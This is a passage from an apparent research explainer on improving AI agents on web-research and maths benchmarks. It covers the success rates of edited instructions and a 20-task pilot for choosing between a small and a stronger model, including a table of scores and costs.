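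The edited attempts succeeded 18% to 28% of the time on web research tasks and 49% of the time on maths problems. Some of these successes may be luck, and replaying the same steps without an edit would show how many. The model that wrote the edits also had the correct answer to the task, so some edits may have given the team hints about the answer as well as a correction.

A failed edit is even harder to interpret. On the harder web tasks, about 60% of the tests were inconclusive, mostly because the agents didn't or couldn't follow the new instruction. In one case the edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool to do this. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, agents with edited instructions solved three previously inconclusive cases.

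### Choosing with a small pilot

Jin and colleagues also tried to predict the best change for each task. Programs that chose a change based on the task's text scored at most 40.1%, while always using the feedback scaffold with the Trace2Skill skill scored 45.3%. Switching to a stronger model only after a visible sign of trouble added only about one point, because 89% of the remaining failures had no such sign.

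Choosing once per benchmark worked better. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.6-sol on 20 tasks with known answers and used the stronger model for the whole benchmark only if it scored higher on those 20. They simulated this with existing results from five benchmarks and four skill conditions, and averaged over 200 random orders of the tasks:

| Policy | Average score | Cost per 1,000 tasks |
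|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen3.5-9B | 42.3 | $0.00 |
| Always GPT-5.6-sol | 53.5 | $8.32 |
| Choose after 20 tasks | 57.4 | $5.31 |
| Perfect choice for each benchmark and skill | 58.1 | $4.89 |

The pilot beat the stronger model by 3.9 points and cost 36% less. The cost figures exclude the work of labelling the 20 tasks and count Qwen3.5-9B as free because it ran on the researchers' own computers. Nearly half of the 3.9 points can come from one of the 20 combinations, the Hotpot Context skill that made GPT-5.6-sol write worksheets, so a developer who had already discarded that skill would gain less.

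The same kind of pilot gained almost nothing when the choice was between the interface and feedback scaffolds, because feedback was rarely worse and cost about the same. A pilot is most useful when either option could be clearly better. It also tests the exact model, skill and scaffold that the developer plans to use together, so the developer doesn't have to assume that their separate effects add up.
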